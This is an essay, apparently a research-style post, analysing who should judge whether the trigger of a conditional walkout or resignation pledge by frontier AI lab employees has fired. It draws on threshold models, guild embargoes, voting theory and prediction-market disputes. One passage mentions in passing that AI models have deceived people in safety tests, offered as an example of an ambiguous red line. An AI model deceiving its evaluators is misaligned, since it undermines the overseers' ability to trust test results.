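# Who decides whether the trigger of an AI employee pledge has fired

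## What an employee pledge promises and what has to be decided

A conditional pledge is a promise by employees to make a sacrifice, such as stopping work or resigning, if a stated condition comes true. In 2026 some people worried about the dangers of advanced AI suggested such pledges for staff at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The employees who sign are called signatories, and the condition is called the trigger. An organizer writes the text, collects the signatures and keeps the list of names.

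Somebody also has to decide whether the trigger has fired. The person or body that decides is the adjudicator, and the decision is the verdict. The four obvious candidates for adjudicator are the signatories, by vote; a panel of outsiders named in the pledge; the private evaluators and government safety institutes that test AI models from outside the companies; and the organizer. So far, advocates of these pledges have written a lot about the promise but very little about the verdict.

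### Why the promise is conditional

An employee who resigns alone changes little at a large company and gives up whatever influence they had inside it. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning about the risks that AI companies were taking. Key staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

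*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. It suggests that uneasy researchers may carry on partly because they feel powerless to change course alone. Its proposed remedy draws on the assurance contract, in which each person agrees to act only if enough others do.

Let c(n) be what each participant loses in a walkout of n people, and b(n) what the walkout's effect is worth to each of them. For one person alone, c(1) is larger than b(1), because the company replaces them and carries on. As n grows, the effect gets bigger and each participant probably loses less, since a company cannot easily punish or replace hundreds of people at once. If b(N) exceeds c(N) at some number N, it is reasonable to make a promise that binds only when N people join. Below N, the signatory has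 no obligation to act. An employee who expects N colleagues to sign anyway can still free-ride, getting b(N) without any risk by not signing.

Crowdfunding works on the same principle, since Kickstarter charges a backer's card only if the project reaches its funding goal. But Kickstarter takes the money automatically, while a signatory has to stay away from work the next morning, believing that the others will too. So a verdict on an employee pledge has to be right, and several hundred people have to believe it at roughly the same time.

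### A trigger that needs counting

Under the May 2026 proposal, each signatory would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign the same text. The proposal leaves N and K open. "Walking away" covers vacation, a sabbatical, unpaid leave, an unauthorized walkout, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety work. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

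A survey would come first, to find out whether any version of the promise is acceptable. Then a secure website would collect pledges from people who sign with their real names and prove where they work. The organizer would keep the names secret until the trigger fires. The site would show a running tally for each lab under a code letter, such as 27 at Org. A, 98 at Org. B and 125 at Org. C in the proposal's made-up example. Signatories could watch the numbers and make plans as the threshold came near.

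This is a head-count condition, which is met when enough people have signed, so it can be decided by arithmetic. Suppose those three tallies covered every lab. If N is 25, the trigger has fired. If N is 30, it has not, even though 250 people have signed, because Org. A is three signatures short. Another hundred signatures at Org. C would not change that.

Letting the lowest tally decide means that every lab must reach the threshold, so no company loses its researchers alone. This addresses a fear described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that any lab slowing down alone risks commercial and technological defeat. But it also lets a single company block the whole pledge by keeping its own staff from signing. The count seems most likely to stall at the Chinese labs, where the proposal's author expects closer government scrutiny and sees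 fewer precedents for collective action.

Some judgment remains even here, because someone has to decide whether contractors, people on parental leave, and safety researchers who do no capabilities work count as employees. The list also needs upkeep, since the author wants signatories to be able to revoke their pledges and thinks they should do so when they leave the lab where they signed. Checking employment is harder, because the author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without some risk of exposure. But an organizer can settle most of these questions in writing beforehand, and two honest people with the same list and rules should get the same number.

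### A trigger that needs judgment

A different design came out of online discussion about whether AI safety staff should unionize. It responds to the complaint that AI companies attract safety-minded researchers with promises the companies later drop. A researcher who told the boss "I'll quit if you start racing" must then either leave to no effect or stay and not be believed the next time.

American labor law makes a union poorly suited to this kind of pledge. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and AI safety policy would be hard to include among these. The Act also doesn't cover supervisors, who may include some team leads. Under the Supreme Court's 1938 *Mackay Radio* decision, employers may permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands.

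The alternative is a joint threat without a union. Many employees sign the same agreement to resign if their company crosses a stated red line, and the company learns how many have signed. Crossing the line is an event condition, meaning one that is met when something happens in the world. A third party could hold the names and report the total. It could also rule on whether the company has crossed the line, although the proposer concedes that this may only shift the problem to someone else.

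That concession seems right. A third party can decide in the signatories' place, but the question is no easier to answer. Suppose staff had promised in 2020 to stop work once AI systems behaved deceptively. Models have since deceived people in safety tests. One reader would say the trigger fired long ago. Another would object that a contrived test should not count, or that the staff obviously meant deception on a larger scale. Both readers have the same test results but disagree about what the pledge's wording covers.

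Drafting can narrow the gap, within limits. A trigger has to be serious enough that people would quit over it and early enough that their leaving still makes a difference. Few researchers will forfeit a fortune in unvested shares (stock the company has promised but not yet handed over) because of one disturbing test result. The company will also read the pledge, and its best response is to do whatever the wording still permits, so an adjudicator should expect borderline cases, including some the company has created deliberately.

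Another approach is to tie the condition to a test, so that as much as possible is settled in advance. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes such a scheme for companies. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. An employee pledge could use the same kind of condition, but many employees, unlike the company, can neither run the tests nor read the results. Somebody would still have to judge whether the company chose the right test and ran it properly.

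A pledge can combine the two kinds of condition, so that signatories resign if the company crosses the line *and* at least N of them have signed. A red-line pledge probably needs both, because an event condition alone could oblige six people to resign without the protection of a larger group.

A brief search of news and web pages in December 2026 found no employee pledge in force that depends on a triggering event and names an adjudicator. This is weak evidence that none exists, since signatories would have good reason to keep one quiet. Staff have acted publicly in other ways. Google DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The July statement Pacing the Frontier had 1,224 signatures from frontier-lab employees, by the count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee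 Open Letter*, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). No adjudicator seems to have ruled on a pledge like this yet, so most of the evidence about who would do it well has to come from bodies that do a comparable job elsewhere.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An adjudicator can make two mistakes. A false alarm is a verdict that the trigger has fired when it has not. A missed trigger occurs when the trigger has fired but the adjudicator either rules that it has not or gives no verdict. Giving no verdict counts as a miss because everyone goes on working, as they would if the adjudicator had ruled that the trigger had not fired.

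A false alarm harms signatories first. They may lose pay, shares or the job itself, and the organizer cannot make their names private again after publishing them. Foreign staff can lose more. According to the May 2026 proposal, a worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled employees, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing the job. The harm also depends on what signatories promised to do. Those who mistakenly walked out for K months can try to go back, but those who resigned have already carried out their only threat.

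If employees act on the pledge when its trigger has not fired, the company loses researchers it needed and may fall behind competitors whose staff stayed. That could also hurt the public if the competitors are less careful. A commenter on the proposal guessed in May 2026 that the labs the commenter trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If that was roughly right, a mistaken six-month stoppage that did not include those labs could have let them take the lead. People would also have less reason to believe the next alarm.

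A missed trigger does the company little harm at first, and may even benefit it. The public bears most of the damage, because the work continues and threatens the harm the red line was meant to prevent. Signatories also suffer that harm, and they keep contributing to it. Some of them might have spoken up or left on their own if they had not been waiting for the pledge. Delay may also weaken the threat of a walkout. In the discussion under the proposal, its author thought that labs still needed their human researchers but that a walkout might not matter for much longer.

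For an adjudicator, declaring that the trigger has fired is a better choice than keeping silent when the probability that it has fired, p, is greater than F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed trigger. This is because declaring has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and keeping silent has an expected harm of pM. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

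Nobody can measure F and M precisely, but the formula explains why people disagree about who should adjudicate. A company bears most of F and, in the short run, little of M, so it will want near certainty. A member of the public who fears a catastrophe will accept much weaker evidence. Signatories fall in between and differ among themselves, because an engineer with savings and citizenship risks less than a colleague on a visa. Two adjudicators could therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. A pledge could prevent some of these disagreements by stating how sure the adjudicator must be, but the red-line design does not yet do this.

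### Five tests for an adjudicator

The first question about any candidate adjudicator is how easily it could be captured, meaning influenced through money, access, appointments or pressure by someone with a stake in the verdict. The company has an obvious motive, since it wants to hear that the trigger has not fired. A rival firm or a campaign group might want the opposite verdict just as much. The risk depends partly on who pays the adjudicator, who picks its members, and who can cut off the information it relies on.

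Speed is the time from the event to the verdict, and it is best judged against the company's own schedule. A correct finding may in practice amount to a missed trigger if it arrives after the company has trained or released the model. Signatories can see a head-count condition approaching by watching a running tally, whereas an event can catch everyone unprepared.

A competent adjudicator has both the skill to interpret the evidence and access to it. A professor of machine learning who cannot see the test results is not competent to decide. A head-count condition requires little skill or access, since the adjudicator only has to be able to confirm that the people on the list work where they say they do. An event condition may require judging whether a model that failed a dangerous-capability test would be dangerous in use.

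An adjudicator also has to keep two kinds of secret. One is the list of signatories, which a company could use to target them one at a time before there are enough of them to be safe. The other is the company's own information, which will often be the only proof that it crossed a red line, and which employees may have signed agreements not to disclose. The two need different protections. An adjudicator checking a head-count condition needs the names but no company secrets, while one judging whether a red line was crossed could do so without knowing who signed.

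The last test is the risk of a split verdict, in which the adjudicator's members, or rival adjudicators, openly disagree. This rarely happens with a count but easily can with a judgment about a red line. A signatory who would have walked out after a unanimous finding then has to guess how several hundred colleagues will respond to a divided one.

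## Why a divided verdict can undo a pledge

Nobody can force signatories to walk out, and neither the organizer nor the adjudicator can dock their pay for staying, so a verdict works only through what it leads people to expect. An engineer who reads that the trigger has fired learns something about her company. She also learns that several hundred colleagues have read the same announcement and know she has read it too. If the announcement is clear, each of them has good reason to expect the others to leave.

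A signatory learns as much about the company from a split verdict as from a unanimous one, perhaps more, but she learns much less about her colleagues, whom she is relying on for safety in numbers.

Sociologists, economists and political scientists have worked on versions of this problem for decades, although they had riots, governments and medieval trade in mind.

### How many others have to act

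*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the simplest account. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In a strike, one of the paper's examples, being one of only a few strikers is risky, so teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it. An AI researcher on an employer-sponsored visa would presumably have a higher threshold than a colleague who is a citizen.

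Granovetter's main illustration is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The instigator breaks a window, each new rioter brings in the next, and all 100 riot. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

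Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit this work with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among them. In one calculation, Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was just above that, with the same average. So an organizer whose survey found strong average support among signatories would still not know whether a walkout would hold.

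A riot needs an instigator, and conditional pledges exist because few employees want that role. In a pledge, the verdict takes the instigator's place by giving everyone a reason to leave together, but it is uncertain whether enough people will leave to stop the rest from going back. The economist Thomas Schelling found that models of this kind can have several stable outcomes, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. The same signatories might all stay at work or all stay out, depending on what they expect the others to do.

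### Two hundred signatories

Suppose 200 people have signed, in four groups of 50. Members of the boldest group will act only if at least 40 people do, themselves included. The other groups need at least 80, 120 and 160. The adjudicator announces that the trigger has fired. People who reject the finding stay at work, and everyone can see how many accept it.

If 90% of each group accept the verdict, 45 people in each are willing to act and the total is 180. Even the most cautious group needs only 160, so all 180 act.

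If 78% of the signatories accept the verdict, 39 people in each of the four groups are willing to act, or 156 in total. The most cautious group needs 160, so its 39 members stay at work, leaving 117. The next group needs 120, so it drops out too, leaving 78. The third group needs 80 and also drops out. The last 39 people need 40, so they stay at work as well, and nobody acts on the verdict.

The tipping point is 80% acceptance of the verdict, because 80% of the 200 signers is the 160 people that the most cautious group requires. A change of opinion about the verdict among 24 people can turn a walkout of 180 into no walkout. A head-count condition in the pledge would not have prevented this, because the pledge had 200 signatures and would have met a requirement of 160. Such a condition covers only promises, which the organizer can count in advance, and nobody can count how many people accept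 a verdict until there is one.

### What makes the collapse so sharp

This example ends in total collapse because each departure leaves slightly fewer people than the next group needs. The table below changes one assumption at a time but keeps overall acceptance at 78%, so 44 people still reject the verdict.

| Change to the example | People who act |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| The group that needed 120 people needs only 100 | 117 |
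| Three accepting members of each group act whatever the others do | 120 |
| All 44 doubters are in the most cautious group | 150 |
| All 44 doubters are in the boldest group | 0 |

Twelve determined people are enough to keep 120 out. Much also depends on who the doubters are. If they all belong to the most cautious group, the other three groups still have 150 people and need only 120. Doubt is probably concentrated in that group, since people with more to lose have more reason to look for flaws in the finding. To that extent, the original example is too pessimistic.

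Real thresholds don't come in blocks of 50 either. If the signatories' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 160, the tipping point would still be 80% acceptance. But at 78%, the number willing to act would shrink by only about 2.5% each time the signatories reconsidered, from 156 to 152 to 148, so an organizer might have time to notice and respond.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows how many colleagues accept the verdict. Granovetter describes cases in which enough people are ready to act but don't know it, because those who have decided keep quiet. Sociologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 90% of signatories accept the verdict but everyone thinks only 79% do. All 180 stay at work, although they would have left if they had known the real figure. Overestimating support can start a walkout that cannot last. If 78% accept the verdict but everyone thinks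 85% do, 156 people leave on Monday morning, and the walkout begins to collapse when they find out how many have joined it.

People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has. He sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100, so he would stay out if he weighed everyone equally. But 15 of the 20 people he knows have joined. If he counts friends double, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. The same arithmetic could keep a signatory at her desk when most of the company accepts the verdict but most of her own team doesn't. When Granovetter's group simulated friendships like these in the crowd where all 100 people had rioted, the most common result in most settings was a single rioter.

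### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Thresholds explain why signatories need to know how many others accept a verdict, but not how several hundred people with different opinions come to accept the same one. Political scientists have studied this problem in relations between citizens and governments.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials will respect limits on their power only if it is in their interest, which requires citizens to be ready to resist together. But citizens are in different positions, and they struggle to agree on a common response without some central guidance. Pledge signatories have the same difficulty. A safety researcher might resign over a skipped test that a product engineer considers a technicality.

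Dragu and Polborn study officials whose position is closer to that of AI company staff, because a government has told them to carry out the violation themselves. Legal limits that everyone knows help each official predict what the others will do. An AI company also needs its employees' work to cross a red line, so employees have some power if they refuse together.

Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask how ordinary people could enforce rules without a central authority. People can punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation, but they first need a shared way of deciding what deserves punishment. In the model behind this argument, a seller deals with two buyers, and only a boycott by both would deter cheating. Neither buyer can see what the other counts as cheating, so neither knows when to join a boycott. The solution is an institution that publicly classifies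 the seller's conduct as wrongful or acceptable. It has no power over anyone and only has to give an answer that both buyers can see and that each expects the other to follow.

A buyer will join a boycott even if she thinks the ruling that triggered it is mistaken, as long as the institution's rulings match her own view often enough to make the arrangement worth keeping. If she stays out, the seller and the other buyer conclude that she has given up on the arrangement, and the threat of future boycotts disappears.

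Ambiguous rulings undermine this arrangement. If the buyers can honestly disagree about what the institution has ruled, nobody can tell whether a buyer who fails to boycott has abandoned the system or only read the ruling differently. Hadfield and Weingast therefore expect workable systems to have a single final arbiter, as many countries have a supreme court. They also expect the arbiter to be neutral, partly because a biased arbiter's rulings are harder to predict.

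The case for one clear public answer applies fairly well to an employee pledge, but the motive for obeying that answer applies less well. Buyers expect to deal with the seller again, so they have a reason to maintain the threat, whereas a researcher who resigns gains little from preserving the system for next time. A promise to stop work for a few months fits the model better, because the signatories could return and might need to act together again.

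### Merchant guilds and their embargoes

The best historical evidence comes from medieval traders who had to decide together when to stop dealing with a city. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) developed a theory of how merchant guilds, associations of traders from the same town or region, protected their members abroad. Greif gave a longer account in the book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

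A ruler could promise foreign merchants safety and then profit by robbing them or letting others do it. A cheated merchant could refuse to come back, but that would barely affect a busy trading city. Let f(x) be the value of trade when x merchants visit. It reaches its maximum at x*, where one more merchant adds nothing, so f′(x*) = 0. A ruler who cheats a handful of merchants at that point saves the cost of protecting them and loses almost no future tax. Much the same is true of a large AI company that loses one unhappy engineer.

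When a guild could call an embargo, the city risked losing every merchant's trade. In the model, the city then stays honest as long as c ≤ γ(τ − c), where c is its cost of protecting each unit of trade, τ is the tax it collects on that unit, and γ is the weight it gives to future income. At this stage, the guild can announce an embargo but cannot punish merchants who ignore it. Greif presents this result and then questions it. Merchants obey in the model because they expect the city to cheat anyone who breaks the embargo, but a city short of trade has good reason to treat those merchants well, since each one is worth more to it when fewer come.

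Guilds also had to establish that someone had broken an agreement, which was often unclear when news traveled slowly and contracts could be read in several ways. In 1261 merchants from Ghent, Ypres and three other towns agreed to stop trading with anyone in England who cheated them over wool and refused to make amends. Each town was to have one man "to view and judge the grievances." These men were to decide whether the condition for a boycott had been met, a condition much like the one in a red-line pledge.

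The account of German merchants in Bruges in Greif's chapter shows how much depended on holding the group together. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants there moved their trade to the town of Aardenburg in protest at repeated abuses. After two years of negotiation, Bruges signed a new agreement. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organized, but ignored its promises to the Germans. Their local office spoke only for the Germans in the city at the time and could not stop other Germans from coming to trade.

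The German towns learned to enforce embargoes among themselves. When merchants from Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut them out of every German trading office abroad. A new embargo of Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, succeeded even though only the Germans took part. In 1358 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, called another embargo, and Bruges tried to break it by offering trade privileges to individual cities. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member that risked permanent exclusion, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360, and this time the agreement described the merchants' privileges in enough detail to discourage one-sided readings.

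An employee pledge shares the Hansa's problem but lacks its means of punishing members who break ranks. Guild members often had monopoly rights and toll exemptions at home, which the guild could take away. The only penalty an organizer can impose on a signatory who stays at work is perhaps a damaged reputation, and even that is impossible if the names remain secret. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, takes a darker view of guilds, as a way for their members and political elites to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. On either account, guild members had a financial reason to stay loyal that signatories would lack.

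Demanding compensation may be a substitute for punishment. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) shows in a formal model that demanding compensation from the ruler could make a boycott self-enforcing, so that no merchant gained by breaking it. Signatories could similarly agree that nobody returns until the company has reinstated everyone who left and made up their lost pay. The analogy is loose, though, because a company may prefer to hire replacements if it can.

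### How an employer can use a split

An AI company could copy what Bruges tried with Cologne. As researchers walk out, those who remain become more valuable, and the company can afford to offer them more money or better jobs. It can also make concessions that appeal to one side of a disagreement. Suppose a panel agrees that the company skipped a safety test but splits over whether this crossed the red line. The company then promises to run the test next month. This satisfies signatories who saw a minor breach, but not those who saw evidence of a deeper problem. Even if the promise is sincere, the walkout loses part of its support.

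A divided verdict makes the finding easier for the company to dispute. The company can publish its own account, quote the dissenting panelists and ask for time to investigate. Even signatories who are unconvinced will wonder whether their colleagues agree with the company. They can't easily tell whether the company is stalling or has a fair objection, because it would ask for more time in either case.

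In the example with 90% acceptance, 180 people are ready to act and the most cautious group will act only if at least 160 people do, so the company has to win over 21. If all 21 come from the most cautious group, the rest of that group drops out and the other 135 people still act. If all 21 come from the boldest group, nobody acts. The boldest signatories may be the hardest to win over, but they probably also care most about the red line, so a concession on safety could persuade people who would refuse a bonus.

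If the split becomes apparent only after the walkout has begun, the people who have already left bear the consequences. The most cautious go back first, and each return makes those still out easier to identify and replace. The boldest, who needed the fewest others to join them before walking out, hold out longest and end up in the smallest group. Anyone who has resigned can return only if the company agrees to rehire them. The German merchants who went back to Bruges after their first embargo endured worse treatment than other foreigners for years.

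### The case against a show of unity

When adjudicators present a united front despite private doubts, they can lead people to walk out over a false alarm. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 60% chance that the trigger has fired, but announces only that it has. By the earlier formula, a signatory who considers a false alarm and a missed trigger equally bad should act if the probability is above 50%, so the announcement leads her to the right choice. A colleague on a visa who considers a false alarm four times as bad should act only if it is above 80%. That colleague would have stayed at work if the panel had disclosed its doubts.

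Unity among the signatories can also mislead people. Granovetter recounts a sociologist's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it was right to commit crimes and didn't particularly want to. None could admit this without losing status, so they went along with one another. A close-knit research team could walk out in the same way, each member privately unsure but assuming the rest were certain. Outsiders would then take the walkout as strong evidence against the company.

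Signatories still have some reason to follow a verdict they doubt. Gowder argues in a chapter on the *logic of commitment* that citizens who abandon the law whenever it is inconvenient can't rely on each other to enforce it when they need it. Similarly, signatories who ignored verdicts they disliked could hardly expect their colleagues to follow the next one. But Gowder also warns that people can end up helping to enforce laws that work against them. A pledge that will probably be used only once carries most of that danger and offers less of the benefit.

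Some signatories will act on conscience whatever others do. Threshold models explain little about such people, as Granovetter acknowledges, because their behavior does not depend on how many others act. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 resigned while others who shared the same fears stayed. People like this mainly want to know whether the company has crossed the line, and a frank account of the adjudicators' disagreement helps them more than a show of unanimity. They also help the other signatories, since a dozen of them among 200 can turn a collapse into a walkout of 120. If they discovered that a panel had concealed its doubts to reassure cautious colleagues, the pledge could lose the people most likely to keep it from collapsing.

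Signatories probably need a single answer about whether to act more than they need agreement on the reasons. A panel could declare that the trigger has fired and still report that some members disagreed, although the rules for majorities and published dissents would need careful design. Resignations are harder to undo than stoppages, so a panel judging a pledge to resign has a stronger duty to disclose serious doubts, even if some signatories then decide not to resign.

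## A vote of the signatories

A vote of the signatories on whether the trigger has fired would also show how many of them agree with the result. A nervous signatory would especially want to know that number, and an outside adjudicator could not provide it. But the voters would be judging their own employer with their own jobs at stake, and most would know the evidence only second-hand.

A head-count condition needs no vote. The harder matter is how well several hundred employees would judge an event condition.

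### Running the vote

The organizer first needs a list of eligible voters. Even with one vote per signatory, people will argue over who belongs on the list, as they do in British union recognition, where a union and an employer must settle which workers the union would represent. At the Wikimedia Foundation's UK operation, talks broke down over whether to include managers. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the dispute went to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that rules on recognition, which scheduled a hearing for late October and expected to decide by 20 November. An organizer can avoid a similar delay only by specifying in the pledge who can vote.

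A pledge that covers several companies must also specify whose signatories vote. Staff at the accused company know the most about what happened and have the most to lose. Staff at its rivals might gain from a stoppage at the accused company, and showing them the evidence could reveal trade secrets. It is probably better to let only the accused company's signatories vote, although signatories elsewhere may then be obliged to walk out without having had a vote.

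Someone has to call the vote. If any signatory can do it, one alarmed or mischievous person can force a ballot every week. If only the organizer can, the organizer can make the group miss a trigger by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to require a petition from a tenth of the signatories, or 20 out of 200, and to bar a second vote on the same event unless new evidence appears.

Voters need to see the wording of the trigger, the evidence that the company crossed the line, and the best case that it did not, perhaps in a short file. An employee who drafts the case against the company may be breaking her contract if it bars such criticism. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind's contract for researchers barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, and that the company began looking at amending the clause after a former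 researcher publicized it.

The ballot should be secret. Secrecy protects voters from their managers, and it makes bribery unreliable, because a company that offers someone a bonus for voting no cannot check how that person voted.

If a pledge has 200 signatories and its vote requires a quorum of half and a simple majority of votes cast, 51 people could commit all 200 to a walkout. The pledge could instead require yes votes from more than half of all signatories, which is 101. Abstaining would then have the same effect as voting no, so the company could block the walkout just by persuading enough people that the vote was not worth their time.

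The pledge also needs a deadline for the vote, perhaps four days, and a rule that the result binds the losing side. If yes wins, those who voted no must walk out with everyone else. If no wins, nobody has to walk out, though anyone who voted yes can still resign alone. The May 2026 proposal would let signatories revoke their pledges, but if they can do so after losing, the vote binds only those who already agreed with it. The organizer would have to suspend revocation from the day somebody calls a vote until the walkout ends.

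### How often a majority is right

The classic argument for trusting a vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent of each other. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

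where k is the number of voters who get it right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101, because individual errors mostly cancel out in a large group.

The same formula implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if each voter tends to be wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

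A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes many more missed triggers. Suppose a pledge requires yes votes from two-thirds of the 101 signatories, or 68 people. If the trigger has fired and each voter has a 60% chance of recognizing this, they will reach 68 votes only about 8% of the time and miss the trigger the other 92%.

### Why AI staff are not Condorcet's voters

People who work together rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose 105 signatories belong to five teams of 21, and everyone on a team adopts the opinion of its most respected member, who is right 60% of the time. The vote then effectively has five voters, and the majority is right about 68% of the time. It would be right about 98% of the time if all 105 people judged independently and each was right 60% of the time. If the whole company believes the same rumor, the vote is only as reliable as that rumor.

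Frontier companies also restrict who can see sensitive results, so a few voters may know a great deal and the rest almost nothing. Suppose 11 of the 101 signatories have read the test report and are right 90% of the time, while the other 90 guess. The majority would be right about 82% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if only the 11 readers voted. Asking uninformed signatories to abstain would help if they recognized that they were uninformed, but it conflicts with a rule that counts abstentions as votes against.

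A subtler difficulty arises when voters think carefully about what their vote will do. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examines juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if every other juror has voted guilty. That many guilty votes are strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans toward innocence has reason to vote guilty anyway. If all the jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reveal what each noticed, and the jury can convict an innocent defendant more often than it would under majority rule.

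The same thing could happen with a pledge that requires a large majority. Suppose 11 people vote, nine must vote yes, and each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. One of them has evidence that the trigger has not fired. Her vote matters only if exactly eight of the other ten vote yes. If those ten are voting on their evidence, and the two answers seemed equally likely at the start, she should put the chance that the trigger has fired at about 88%, even counting her own evidence, so she votes yes.

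Under a simple majority, a signatory's vote matters only when the other ten split five to five. Their evidence then cancels out, so she does best to follow her own, provided she considers a false alarm and a missed trigger about equally bad. The colleague on a visa from the earlier example fears a false alarm more and wants to be 80% sure the trigger has fired before voting yes. When the others are tied, her evidence can never make her more than 60% sure, so she votes no whatever she has seen. A tally of votes like hers reflects how much people have to lose as well as what they know.

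### Equity, managers and late arrivals

Many signatories hold unvested shares, which give them a reason to hope that the trigger has not fired. Even honest signatories may therefore take an ambiguous test result to mean that it hasn't.

Even a modest lean of this kind can ruin a vote when the average voter seems competent. Suppose each of 101 voters correctly clears the company 80% of the time when it has done nothing wrong, but recognizes a crossed line only 40% of the time. If both situations are equally likely, each voter is right 60% of the time on average, the same rate at which the majority of Condorcet's 101 voters was right 98% of the time. In this case, though, the majority almost always clears an innocent company and recognizes a crossed line only about 2% of the time, so nearly all of its errors are missed triggers.

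A company could strengthen that lean without bribing anyone. It could move a vesting date to the month after the vote, or announce a retention bonus for everyone still at work in the new year. A secret ballot would not prevent this, because an offer to all staff doesn't require the company to know how each person voted.

Managers who sign pose a different risk. An executive's one vote among several hundred hardly matters, but signing also gives the executive the evidence file and advance notice of a vote. A team lead may sway a dozen people who depend on her for promotion. The simplest rule keeps anyone who can hire, fire or promote off the roll, but it also excludes some of the people who know most about what the company did.

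Late sign-ups could decide a close result. If 200 signatories would vote yes by 110 to 90, 21 new signatories who all vote no would change the result to 111 to 110 against. Employees loyal to the company might sign up to block a yes, or angry employees might sign up to secure one. The organizer's check that signatories are real employees would not prevent this, because the newcomers are real employees. An organizer could let people sign at any time but allow only those who had signed before the disputed event to vote. Anyone who signed later would knowingly be promising to follow a verdict that others would reach.

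### Token holders who settle bets

Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, settles disputed bets by a vote among people who can have a financial stake in the answer. Somebody proposes an outcome for each bet and puts up a deposit. As *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, the proposal becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, and those go to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA for a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours. The more tokens someone stakes, the more their vote counts. Votes are secret until the polls close, according to DL News, and those who voted with the minority pay a penalty.

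In March 2025 these voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with President Trump. Bettors had staked about $7 million on the outcome. The market resolved to yes even though the two governments had not reached an agreement, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. ForkLog relayed a report that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25% of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

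According to the figures in *SoK* (2025), the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes in late 2025, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any outcome. Under a pledge with one vote per person, a company could not buy a quarter of the votes on the open market, though it could try to gain a few friendly votes by hiring or promoting people.

In a larger dispute that summer, bettors staked $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then appeared in a dark jacket and matching trousers that some news outlets called a suit. The question went to three votes. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "no suit yet" received 92.74% of voting power in the first and 93.76% in the second, and "no suit" received 93.25% in the last. In 2026, bettors wagered on whether the company Strategy would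 sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May, but voters chose "no" with 98.6% of voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

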